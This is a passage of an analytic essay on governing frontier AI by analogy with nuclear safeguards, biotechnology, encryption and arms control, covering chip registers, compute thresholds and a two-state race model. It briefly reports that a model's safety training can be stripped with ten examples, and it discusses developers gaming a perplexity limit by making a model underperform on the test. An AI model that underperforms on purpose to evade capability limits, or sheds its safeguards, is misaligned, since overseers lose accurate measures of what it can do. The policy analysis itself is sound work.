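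Both disagreements have a sensible explanation. For low-risk AI, Vermeer considers risk first, and if it is minimal, the other three features hardly matter. Adding up points can instead favor a precedent that matches on two less important features over one that matches on risk. For dangerous and accessible AI, he looks at how the old policy turned out. A close match is a reason to expect the same difficulties and, if the old policy failed, to avoid it.

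### Changing the answers and the weights

To test the frontier training run's perfect score, the next table changes one of its four answers at a time from "yes" to "no".

| Answer changed to "no" | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering, not dual-use | Genetic engineering, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Risks | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dual use | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
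| High barriers | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical assets | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With Vermeer's original codes for the precedents, any one of these four changes removes nuclear technology's outright lead. It loses to the internet if AI's risks are coded as low, and it ties with at least one other precedent in the other three cases. The four changes are not equally likely, since hardly anyone would argue that frontier AI is not dual-use.

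The answer on barriers is much less certain. Ho and colleagues cite a steep fall in computing costs, which suggests that "decreasing" might be more accurate than "yes" for any given capability. With that change, nuclear technology scores 3.5, the internet 3, and encryption 2.5. Genetic engineering scores 2.5 if it is not dual-use and 3.5, the same as nuclear technology, if it is.

Changing the weights, which are often the first thing critics complain about, has no effect on the two perfect matches in the worked example, because a precedent that matches on every feature gets the maximum score under any set of positive weights. Its score can fall only if an answer changes or a new feature is added.

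The weights matter a great deal when no precedent matches AI on every feature. Suppose the barriers are low and the other three answers are still "yes". With the original codes, nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering tie on 3 points. Each misses on one feature: nuclear technology on barriers, encryption on physical assets and genetic engineering on dual use. The precedent that misses on the feature with the smallest weight wins, so an analyst who set the weights after seeing the table could choose among the three. Giving dual use the least weight, for example, would select genetic engineering.

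Vermeer's four histories offer some basis for choosing weights. He concludes that effective governance has mostly concentrated on physical assets, because knowledge and software are far harder to control. Doubling the weight for physical assets removes encryption from the three-way tie but leaves nuclear technology and genetic engineering tied at 4 points each.

Risk can also have a heavier weight. For the low-risk translation model, doubling the weight of risk puts the internet ahead of encryption by 3.5 to 3, which agrees with Vermeer's judgement. Encryption is still the closest match for a dangerous model with released weights, because it matches that model on every feature.

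Some features are so essential to a job that no weight in the matrix is large enough for them. Inspectors, for example, need physical assets to inspect. If AI matched nuclear technology on every feature except that one, it would score 3 out of 4, but this would not mean that inspectors could do three-quarters of the job nuclear inspectors do. It is better to treat such a feature as a condition that AI has to meet before anyone adds up points.

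### Problems that better arithmetic does not fix

Yes/no answers hide large differences. Vermeer writes that the national security risks of spreading encryption are probably smaller than those people associate with AI, yet both would get a "Yes". He also acknowledges in a footnote that the characteristics in his first scenario could describe driverless cars. A driverless-car programme would score 4 against nuclear technology, the same as a frontier training run, although few people want an equivalent of the IAEA for cars. A scale from 0 to 3 would help, but the analyst would have to decide how many deaths a technology must be able to cause to score 3.

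Features can also overlap, so the score counts one fact twice. The training run gets a yes on both barriers and physical assets because it requires many scarce chips. If equally capable models could be trained on ordinary computers, both answers would change. Merging the two rows would reduce nuclear technology's lead over encryption from two points to one. Risk and dual use also overlap, because a technology with seriously harmful uses is by definition risky. Vermeer avoids a contradiction in the internet's column only by using "dual use" to mean commercial and military applications.

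A subtler problem is that the codes describe different periods. The internet's "No" for risks describes its early years, while "decreasing over time" for barriers describes a trend. Hospitals and power companies now use the internet, so the natural code for its risks today would be "Yes". That raises its score for the training run from 2.5 to 3.5. If AI's barriers are also decreasing, the internet matches on all four features and nuclear technology falls to second. But people designed the internet's light-touch institutions in the 1980s, when it seemed harmless, so a match with today's internet would be weak evidence for those institutions. The codes should therefore describe each technology when its governance was taking shape.

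The table also omits two features that Vermeer discusses. He notes that private-sector actors lead development in both AI and genetic engineering, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Adding a row for who leads development leaves nuclear technology on 4 points for the training run and raises genetic engineering, if coded as dual-use, to 4 as well. He also says that the internet's developers shared a culture of openness, and that AI's leading competitors and adversaries may not.

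Other precedents would need different rows. Climate projections run to 2100, but national AI strategies usually look about ten years ahead. Climate scientists largely agree about the cause of warming, while AI researchers disagree widely about AI's risks. Electricity is the same whichever power station supplies it, but AI models differ enough that it makes sense to ask a second one about a diagnosis. Electrification required a new network to every home, while AI spread over networks that already existed.

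An analyst could easily list more than 50 features that matter for governance, and no precedent would match AI on nearly all of them. There are 230,300 ways to choose four features from a list of 50, so an analyst with a favourite precedent could probably find four on which it scores highest, even if every answer is accurate. Choosing features by the mechanism they support, and publishing the ones left out, gives readers some protection against this.

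### Comparisons that do not pick a winner

Some comparisons have no overall score. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses three precedents, each for a different aspect of AI. Nuclear technology is the precedent for risk, because some failures could be irreversible and global. The Industrial Revolution is the precedent for economic transformation, because AI can reorganise work across many industries. Earlier computing revolutions are the precedent for continuity, because falling costs and personalised products spread a tool to more people while a few firms dominate its production.

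Each comparison leads to different policies. The nuclear comparison leads to evaluations, containment and liability, while the industrial one leads to training, infrastructure, competition policy and open standards. Based on the computing comparison, Makrehchi expects market concentration, persistent open-source alternatives and greater loss of privacy, and so recommends investment in open models, affordable compute and products designed for privacy.

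Considering each precedent separately keeps economic similarities from offsetting similarities in catastrophic risk. A scoring table that included the Industrial Revolution would give nuclear technology a lower score for having fewer uses than AI, although this difference doesn't make a dangerous AI system safer. The drawback of the separate approach is that it offers no way to decide what to give up when the comparisons conflict. Open standards and wide access fit the industrial comparison, but under the nuclear one they could spread dangerous capabilities.

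Makrehchi's paper also includes a table that compares AI with personal computing, the internet and smartphones. Its rows cover the task each technology automated, what it made widely available, how far it spread and how quickly. About 10% of the world's people had a personal computer by the mid-1990s, nearly two decades after the technology appeared. About half were online by 2018, and more than 60% had smartphones by 2020. The table lists hundreds of millions of AI users within one to two years. This figure is not quite comparable with the others, which are shares of the population. Hundreds of millions could still be less than a tenth of the world's people, so AI has spread faster than the earlier technologies but not more widely.

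Speed would be a useful addition to Vermeer's table. Makrehchi expects the kind of treaties that worked for arms control to be too slow for AI, because models spread easily once someone releases the weights. An institution could match AI on all four of Vermeer's features and still fail because it is too slow.

In 2017, Allen and Chan instead evaluated how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They emphasised goals such as preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and reducing catastrophic risk, along with problems common to several of the technologies, such as managing commercial interests. Their comparison centres on the record of past policy, which Vermeer discusses at length in his text but leaves out of his table. However, the goals are those of one government, and a policy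 that preserved American leadership would be a failure by China's goals.

According to the same review, some uses of nuclear history, such as its warnings, do not depend on a close resemblance to AI. A match score would also undervalue these uses.

### What a high score is worth

Philosophers have long looked for formal rules that separate good analogies from bad ones. The chapter *Analogy* describes their success as mixed at best. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal schema exists for analogical arguments. A feature matrix is a formal schema, so nobody should expect its totals to decide which precedent fits AI best.

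Bartha wants people to look at how features depend on one another instead of counting similarities, according to a review of his book *By Parallel Reasoning* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Vermeer's text shows why. Besides the table, it lists similarities and differences between AI and each technology. Nuclear technology has three similarities and two differences, and the internet has two and one, so subtracting the differences gives both a score of plus one. But the internet's permissive governance depended on its one listed difference from AI, which is that it posed no overt danger at the start.

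In laboratory studies, people tend to prefer analogies built on relations connected by causes over those built on isolated relations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The encyclopedia also warns that even a well-structured analogy can lead to a false conclusion, and that people need to evaluate what they infer from it.

An analogy can support a strong prediction when similar mathematics describes both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from engineering. The equations for an ideal fluid's flow resemble those for twisting a solid, so an engineer can use a fluid model to predict the stresses in a planned structure. We have no such equation relating barriers to entry to a treaty's success. According to the review, Bartha thinks an analogy can make a conclusion plausible but never do much to support it. That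 seems about right for precedents in AI governance, although several independent cases with the same cause and outcome would be stronger evidence than one.

Vermeer's cases suggest what such evidence might look like. He considers the governance of nuclear technology and the internet mostly successful, and notes that people widely regard Asilomar as a success too. Encryption is his example of failure, and it is the only technology in the table without controllable physical assets, which fits his view that software is hard to govern. But he also blames the failure on the collapse of agreement between the government and the private sector, which has no row in the table. One failure is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. It would help to have a case where the technology was easy to copy but government and industry continued to agree.

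The governance of genetic engineering later had a failure too. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in violation of Chinese regulations. The embryos were physical and strictly regulated, so controllable assets were not enough to prevent this.

There is some evidence that scoring analogies can improve predictions. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts listed analogies to a conflict, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. Across eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were accurate, compared with 32% for experts without the procedure, who did little better than chance. The researchers could check each forecast against the actual decision.

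People who build matrices for AI could make their work easier to check by writing down what they expect to happen. Vermeer comes close when he concludes from the history of genetic engineering that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the risks. The 2023 call for a pause fits this conclusion, since he notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. But he already knew that when he wrote, so a prediction about the next moratorium would be a better test.

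A matrix can also help people find out what they disagree about. If genetic engineering counts as dual-use, it matches nuclear technology on three of the four features and differs only on whether the barriers to development are high. On that feature, two of the analysts give opposite answers for AI. Vermeer lists an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise among the similarities between AI and nuclear technology, while Makrehchi writes that AI has "far lower barriers to entry" than nuclear technology. They may partly be coding different things, as Vermeer is describing what it takes to make the technology viable and Makrehchi is thinking of models and know-how that have already spread. Researchers can estimate how much it would cost a newcomer to build a dangerous model, with and without someone else's published weights.

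## Controlling dangerous capabilities: nuclear safeguards or biotechnology rules

Nuclear safeguards are the obvious precedent for controlling dangerous capabilities if frontier AI stays hard to develop because it takes equipment that inspectors can count. If many people can build or copy the technology, biotechnology rules may be the better guide, because those rules depend more on researchers, funders and suppliers than on inspectors.

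### How the IAEA checks a country's accounts

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how these safeguards work.

1. The state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, uranium mills and some waste sites. It also hands over the floor plans, and inspectors check them during and after construction.
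2. Operators keep accounts of the material. They usually divide a plant into several areas and record what each one holds and what moves between them.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material. They count items, tip containers to test their weight, use radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. They check many containers roughly, to catch someone who has emptied a few, and a random sample precisely, to catch someone who has taken a little from each.
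4. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the stored material. If nobody has, the last count still holds.
5. If something doesn't add up, the agency asks the state to explain, repeats the measurements or requests wider access. It can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving that a weapons programme exists. It is enough that it cannot verify the state's compliance.

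The agency bases the precision and frequency of these checks on what a bomb requires. A "significant quantity" is its estimate of the material needed for one weapon: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. Inspectors come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to detect a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection. Critics say a bomb could need as little as an eighth of the official amounts, and that modern enrichment plants work too fast for these inspection intervals.

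As far as outsiders know, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these agreements. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq ran a weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and the world learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency also missed secret sites in Iran, Libya and Syria. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location and swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. Baker finds no major failure under the protocol, but few states have tested it. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under the protocol, and it denies doing so. The agency still depends on national intelligence services to suggest where to look.

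### What inspectors would count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training an AI model with enriching uranium. Miners dig ore, mills turn it into yellowcake and centrifuges enrich it. For AI, factories make chips and data centres use them to train a model. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods covered by the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

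A "significant quantity" of chips is easy to calculate. Suppose inspectors want to detect a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a theoretical maximum of 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chips do not sustain their maximum during training, so this estimate assumes about a fifth of it, or 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. One chip would then need 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ seconds to finish the run. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so about 32,000 chips could finish it in that time.

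Newer AI chips have more computing power than older ones. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s each.

| Way of doing the run | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| H100s for 90 days | 32,000 |
| Late-2026 TPUs for 90 days | 13,000 |
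| H100s for a year | 7,900 |
| H100s for 90 days, if better methods cut the operations tenfold | 3,200 |

The last row would worry an inspector most, because the number of operations needed may fall much faster than the amount of plutonium in a bomb has. If operations fall as fast as the computing costs that Ho and colleagues cite, about tenfold every two years, a register that can only just detect the run today would miss an equally capable one in 2028.

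Meanwhile, the stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so 32,000 is 0.16% of the total. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, which could in theory finish the run in under two days.

Inspectors could detect even such a small loss by sampling the register at random. If 32,000 chips were missing from a register of 20 million, an inspector who tried to locate about 1,440 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.9984 multiplied by itself 1,440 times is about 0.1. If the stock tripled, as it did in 2025, and the same number were missing, the sample would have to triple too, to about 4,300. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of compute since 2022 has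 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could cover most of the known chips by dealing with a few firms. But sampling can reveal only the loss of chips that were once on the register, and most cheating on nuclear safeguards has taken place outside the declared accounts.

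Even with a perfect count of chips, inspectors could not tell whether any had been used in a forbidden training run, because the chips would still be in their racks, whereas plutonium put into a bomb is missing from the store. If inspectors came every three months, a developer could start a 90-day run after one visit and finish it before the next, and every chip would be present both times. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing. To find out what a country did train, rather than what it could train, inspectors would need a record of what the chips computed.

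### Whether verification is manageable

Baker is cautiously optimistic about getting that record. He proposes requiring mechanisms in the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and inspecting data centres to confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. He then reviews the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations and asks whether they would be any worse for AI.

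On secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, which is arguably more sensitive than the address of a data centre. Under a later treaty, New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. On cost, Baker's rough estimate is that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA planned to spend about $150 million on those safeguards in 2022. Baker made his estimates in 2023, when there were far fewer AI chips. On the lack of precedent, he points out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards first covered research reactors, then all declared facilities and, after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, undeclared ones.

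Baker concludes that the main challenges would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame, provided two preparations come first. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to verify chips without exposing what companies do with them, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. This seems right, but the first preparation is most of the problem. Baker himself lists checking software and computation as something nuclear inspectors never had to do. The second also carries a risk, because Iraq nearly got a bomb while nuclear inspections were still limited.

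A dispute in late 2026 shows that people are far from agreeing on what to measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity is attractive because it measures the model rather than the chips, so a company could not stay under the limit by training more efficiently, as it can with a compute threshold.

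Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Such training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without improving its prediction of text. A nuclear operator can hide plutonium but can't change its mass, whereas an AI developer could deliberately make a model predict the test text badly without weakening its other skills.

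Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit. Training compute is a cruder measure, but it includes reinforcement learning, and a regulator can set a limit before the model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, choose it as the trigger for a global "pause button" because regulators can measure it objectively and step in before dangerous capabilities emerge. They accept that any fixed threshold soon goes out of date, and suggest lowering it whenever tests show that developers have reached the same performance with less compute. That would require regular declarations, which are the first step in nuclear safeguards. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to start by publishing how much compute went into each model, which they could do straight away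 because they already know the figure.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Sastry and colleagues state two limits to their analogy. Chips emit no radiation, so border officials can't detect them the way they detect uranium, and inspectors can't swab a wall for traces of a secret data centre. A large site uses a lot of electricity, though. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents ran on 1.9 gigawatts, and at that rate 32,000 of them would need about 36 megawatts. That much power use is hard to hide completely, but inspectors could not distinguish a forbidden training run from an ordinary one by power use alone.

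The second limit, that trained models can be copied, is more serious. Information about bomb design has spread widely without producing many nuclear powers, because the nuclear material is hard to obtain. But anyone who copies a trained model's weights gets the product of all that computing without doing the training, and can run the model with moderate skill on far fewer chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, which would fall below any compute threshold.

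Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn go further and reject the whole non-proliferation approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of one weapon. A fairly good answer is that controls can leave ordinary uses alone. Nuclear safeguards allow power stations to operate, and Sastry and colleagues want any compute controls to exempt small-scale computing and chips not used for AI, so a hospital's chatbot would not be inspected.

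Horowitz and Kahn also describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They doubt that chips qualify, because smugglers already get advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before US authorities broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which would take a year and a half to complete the run in the table above. Controls that leak at this rate still slow people down, although this was only one network. A separate Chinese supply would be a bigger problem, because it would remove the chokepoint altogether.

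Their third argument is the one that most weakens the comparison with nuclear safeguards. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a state has enough plutonium for one. AI becomes more useful gradually, with no equivalent of a first bomb. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception, but call it ambiguous and unproven. Regulators can still set a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, much as they set speed limits, but nothing in the technology makes that number special, and they would have to keep changing it.

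*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* defends the analogy in general by arguing that nuclear history offers vocabulary and warnings even where the technologies differ. This does not answer these objections, because people want to copy the design of nuclear safeguards. Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards bodies and existing regulators, such as the FDA and ICAO. But those bodies mostly deal with products that someone wants to sell or operate, and they would not notice a dangerous training run that nobody had told them about.

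### How much time controls buy

Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may affect when people get a capability more than whether they get it. Estimates of the delay were available by late 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on benchmark scores, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

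These figures measure how long a capability stays in closed models after the public first gets access to it. The gap is longer if counted from when a company first had the capability, because companies test models before releasing them. The figures don't isolate the effect of chip controls, since a lead can also come from better researchers or more data, and stricter controls might lengthen the lead. Still, the gap is short compared with the decades by which nuclear controls have delayed proliferation. Kimi's three months are about as long as the 90-day training run in the calculation above.

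The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. Bogaart and colleagues report that in one test, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Six months' warning of such a capability would give a browser maker time to speed up its updates. It would be much less useful to a hospital with old equipment, or to a country that wanted to stockpile vaccines against an engineered disease. This evidence suggests that input controls are worth keeping as a way to gain time for other defences. After that, control would depend mostly on rules for a technology that many people already have.

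### Biotechnology and the control of things that multiply

Biologists had to control something that copies itself long before AI developers did. In the early 1970s, they worried that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer in people. A committee of scientists called for a worldwide halt to certain experiments. In a later account quoted by Vermeer, Paul Berg, one of the committee's leaders, said that laboratories in universities and industry all complied. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference in 1975 and joined the agreement on how to resume the experiments. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that assigned experiments to four levels of physical containment. Riskier work also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments were banned. The institutes relaxed the rules from 1978 onward,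 as the feared accidents did not happen.

One of the main reasons for this success was that researchers raised the alarm about their own work, as AI researchers have also done. But AI lacks some of the other conditions that helped. In 1975 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them wanted government grants, and their scientists broadly agreed on what might go wrong. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a public funder has little leverage over them.

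AI today looks more like biotechnology in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. By then CRISPR, a precise and powerful tool, had made gene editing available to many more people. Other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. A Chinese court later sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. Some of the field's leaders called for a global moratorium on such births, but this time other leading scientists thought a moratorium would be unhelpful, partly because the disagreement was now about ethics as well as safety. Voluntary restraint broke down once many people had the tool and no longer agreed about its use. A single breach could also have wider consequences with AI. The Chinese project produced a handful of edited children, but if dangerous model weights were released once, anyone who wanted them could get them.

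States have used treaties to control dangerous biology, alongside researchers' own restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The US government argued that inspections would not catch violators and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.

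Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their stocks and the factories that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors visit both. By 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. A member can also demand an inspection of a suspected secret site in another country, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, but the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had gone on using chemical weapons. Baker counts only one other major non-nuclear arms control agreement since 1945 that requires verification, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have abandoned.

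The two treaties differ partly for physical reasons. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and factories that make that much are fairly easy to find and measure. A biological agent can be grown from a single vial, so measuring the amount in a freezer during an inspection is of little use, and the same equipment is used to make vaccines. Training a frontier model is closer to the chemical case because it takes a large facility, while a finished set of weights is closer to the biological one. Anyone proposing inspections for AI therefore needs to say whether inspectors would look for training facilities or finished weights.

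### Encryption as a warning

The United States has also tried to control encryption research, which people could copy as easily as model weights. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding of this research and failed. Vermeer describes a more successful but often forgotten stage that began in 1979, when the agency talked openly with academics and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

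That agreement broke down as the internet grew and banks, shops and hospitals began to need strong encryption. The government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could not export strong ones unless they met conditions such as reserving a spare key for the authorities. American software firms lost customers to foreign competitors. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and within a few years lawsuits and new legislation had helped to end most of the controls. The rules also harmed security, because some standards had included a weak "export-grade" option to satisfy them, and researchers were still finding flaws linked to such options in 2023.

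Vermeer thinks the controls probably did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption. They worked least well on the people the government worried about most, which is a warning for anyone who wants to ban possession of open weights. The case is a weaker argument against controlling frontier AI before release, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months, an expensive step that regulators could supervise. Encryption had no such step, since a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper.

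### Suppliers and publication

Screening DNA orders is less famous than Asilomar but may be a more useful precedent for AI. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Several large firms formed a group to do this in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance the next year. Screening works even with very many laboratories because most of them buy from far fewer suppliers. It fails when a supplier doesn't screen or when a laboratory has its own machine for making DNA.

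An AI company that keeps its weights to itself can, like a DNA supplier, see what users ask for and refuse dangerous requests. Cloud companies can also check who is renting thousands of chips at once, and Al Ramiah and colleagues include such customer checks in their plan. Open weights are like the laboratory's own machine, because the user no longer has to ask anyone.

Biologists have faced a decision similar to whether to release a model's weights. In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods, and flu researchers paused such work for about a year. In 2012 the board dropped its objection to revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both with their methods. The experiments were already complete, many people had seen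 the results, and the board could only give advice. From 2017 the US health department required a special review before it would fund experiments likely to create such viruses. A review of open weights would probably also have to come before the work starts, in this case before the training run, because a company that has already paid for a model has a strong reason to release it.

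## Bringing rival states to agree: arms control or climate assessment

A country that counts its own chips and reviews its own models is still exposed to whatever a rival builds. Arms control and climate assessment are the main precedents for getting rivals to accept joint limits, but they are based on different views of what prevents agreement. In arms control, governments already know that the weapons are dangerous, but each keeps building because it can't be sure the other will stop. Negotiators therefore look for limits that both sides can check. In climate assessment, governments don't yet agree on how serious the danger is, so scientists establish the facts first and governments bargain later.

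Some people draw on both arms control and climate assessment. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, and he compares the case for an agreement on AI to the management of nuclear risks, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

### A race between two states

A simple game shows how the two ideas fit together. Suppose two states can either race to build a very powerful AI system or hold back. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing also brings a probability p of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. For simplicity, the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. One state's expected results are then:

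| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 − 100p |
| Race | 10 − 100p | −100p |

A state always does 10 points better by racing if its rival races. If its rival holds back, racing is still better when p is below 10%, so each state would want to break an agreement even if it fully trusted the other to keep it. When p is above 10%, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. The remaining problem is then trust, which inspection could help with.

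A climate-style panel could therefore be useful if the risk, p, is above 10% and governments don't know it. Arms control could then follow. But both states have to believe the panel. If one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%, the second will race, and the first will then race too. The numbers are invented, and a government that cares more about losing to its rival would need a higher p before it held back. If winning and losing counted for 20 instead of 10, the threshold would be 20%.

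More elaborate models support the same conclusion. A RAND model suggests that states will continue to have reasons to speed up until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each government knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks such as misuse to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Neither result shows whether real governments would believe the evidence.

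### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first attempt at nuclear arms control suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough to make rival states agree. In June 1946, ten months after the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with his plan for an international nuclear authority. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a state that cheated, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

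The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons before working out the controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

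*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises two explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame early Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study mentioned earlier, put more weight on Soviet suspicion of American dominance. The difference matters because better diplomats might have avoided the secrecy and clumsy politics, but the unequal starting position would have remained.

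The dispute over the order of steps supports Boudreaux and colleagues. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. No order was safe for both sides, and a better scientific report on the effects of a bomb would not have changed that.

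Zaidi and Dafoe write that officials seriously discussed giving up the bomb only from 1944 to 1951, and that they had to design a new institution while relations were getting worse.

### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required less of the most powerful countries, since the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to pursue disarmament without a deadline. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting them. For example, neither wanted West Germany to have a bomb. The Soviet Union objected to an American plan for a jointly crewed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, and the United States dropped it.

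Countries without the bomb got access to peaceful nuclear technology under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many were also allies that the United States had promised to defend. They accepted the treaty for only 25 years at first, and members made it permanent in 1995. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrain other countries before they agreed to restrain themselves, which was harder. They first capped their own long-range missile launchers in 1972, at roughly the numbers they already had. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to agree on keeping AI that can design weapons away from terrorists than on limiting their own laboratories. Even that would be awkward while Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement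 on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability", as they eventually did of nuclear stability.

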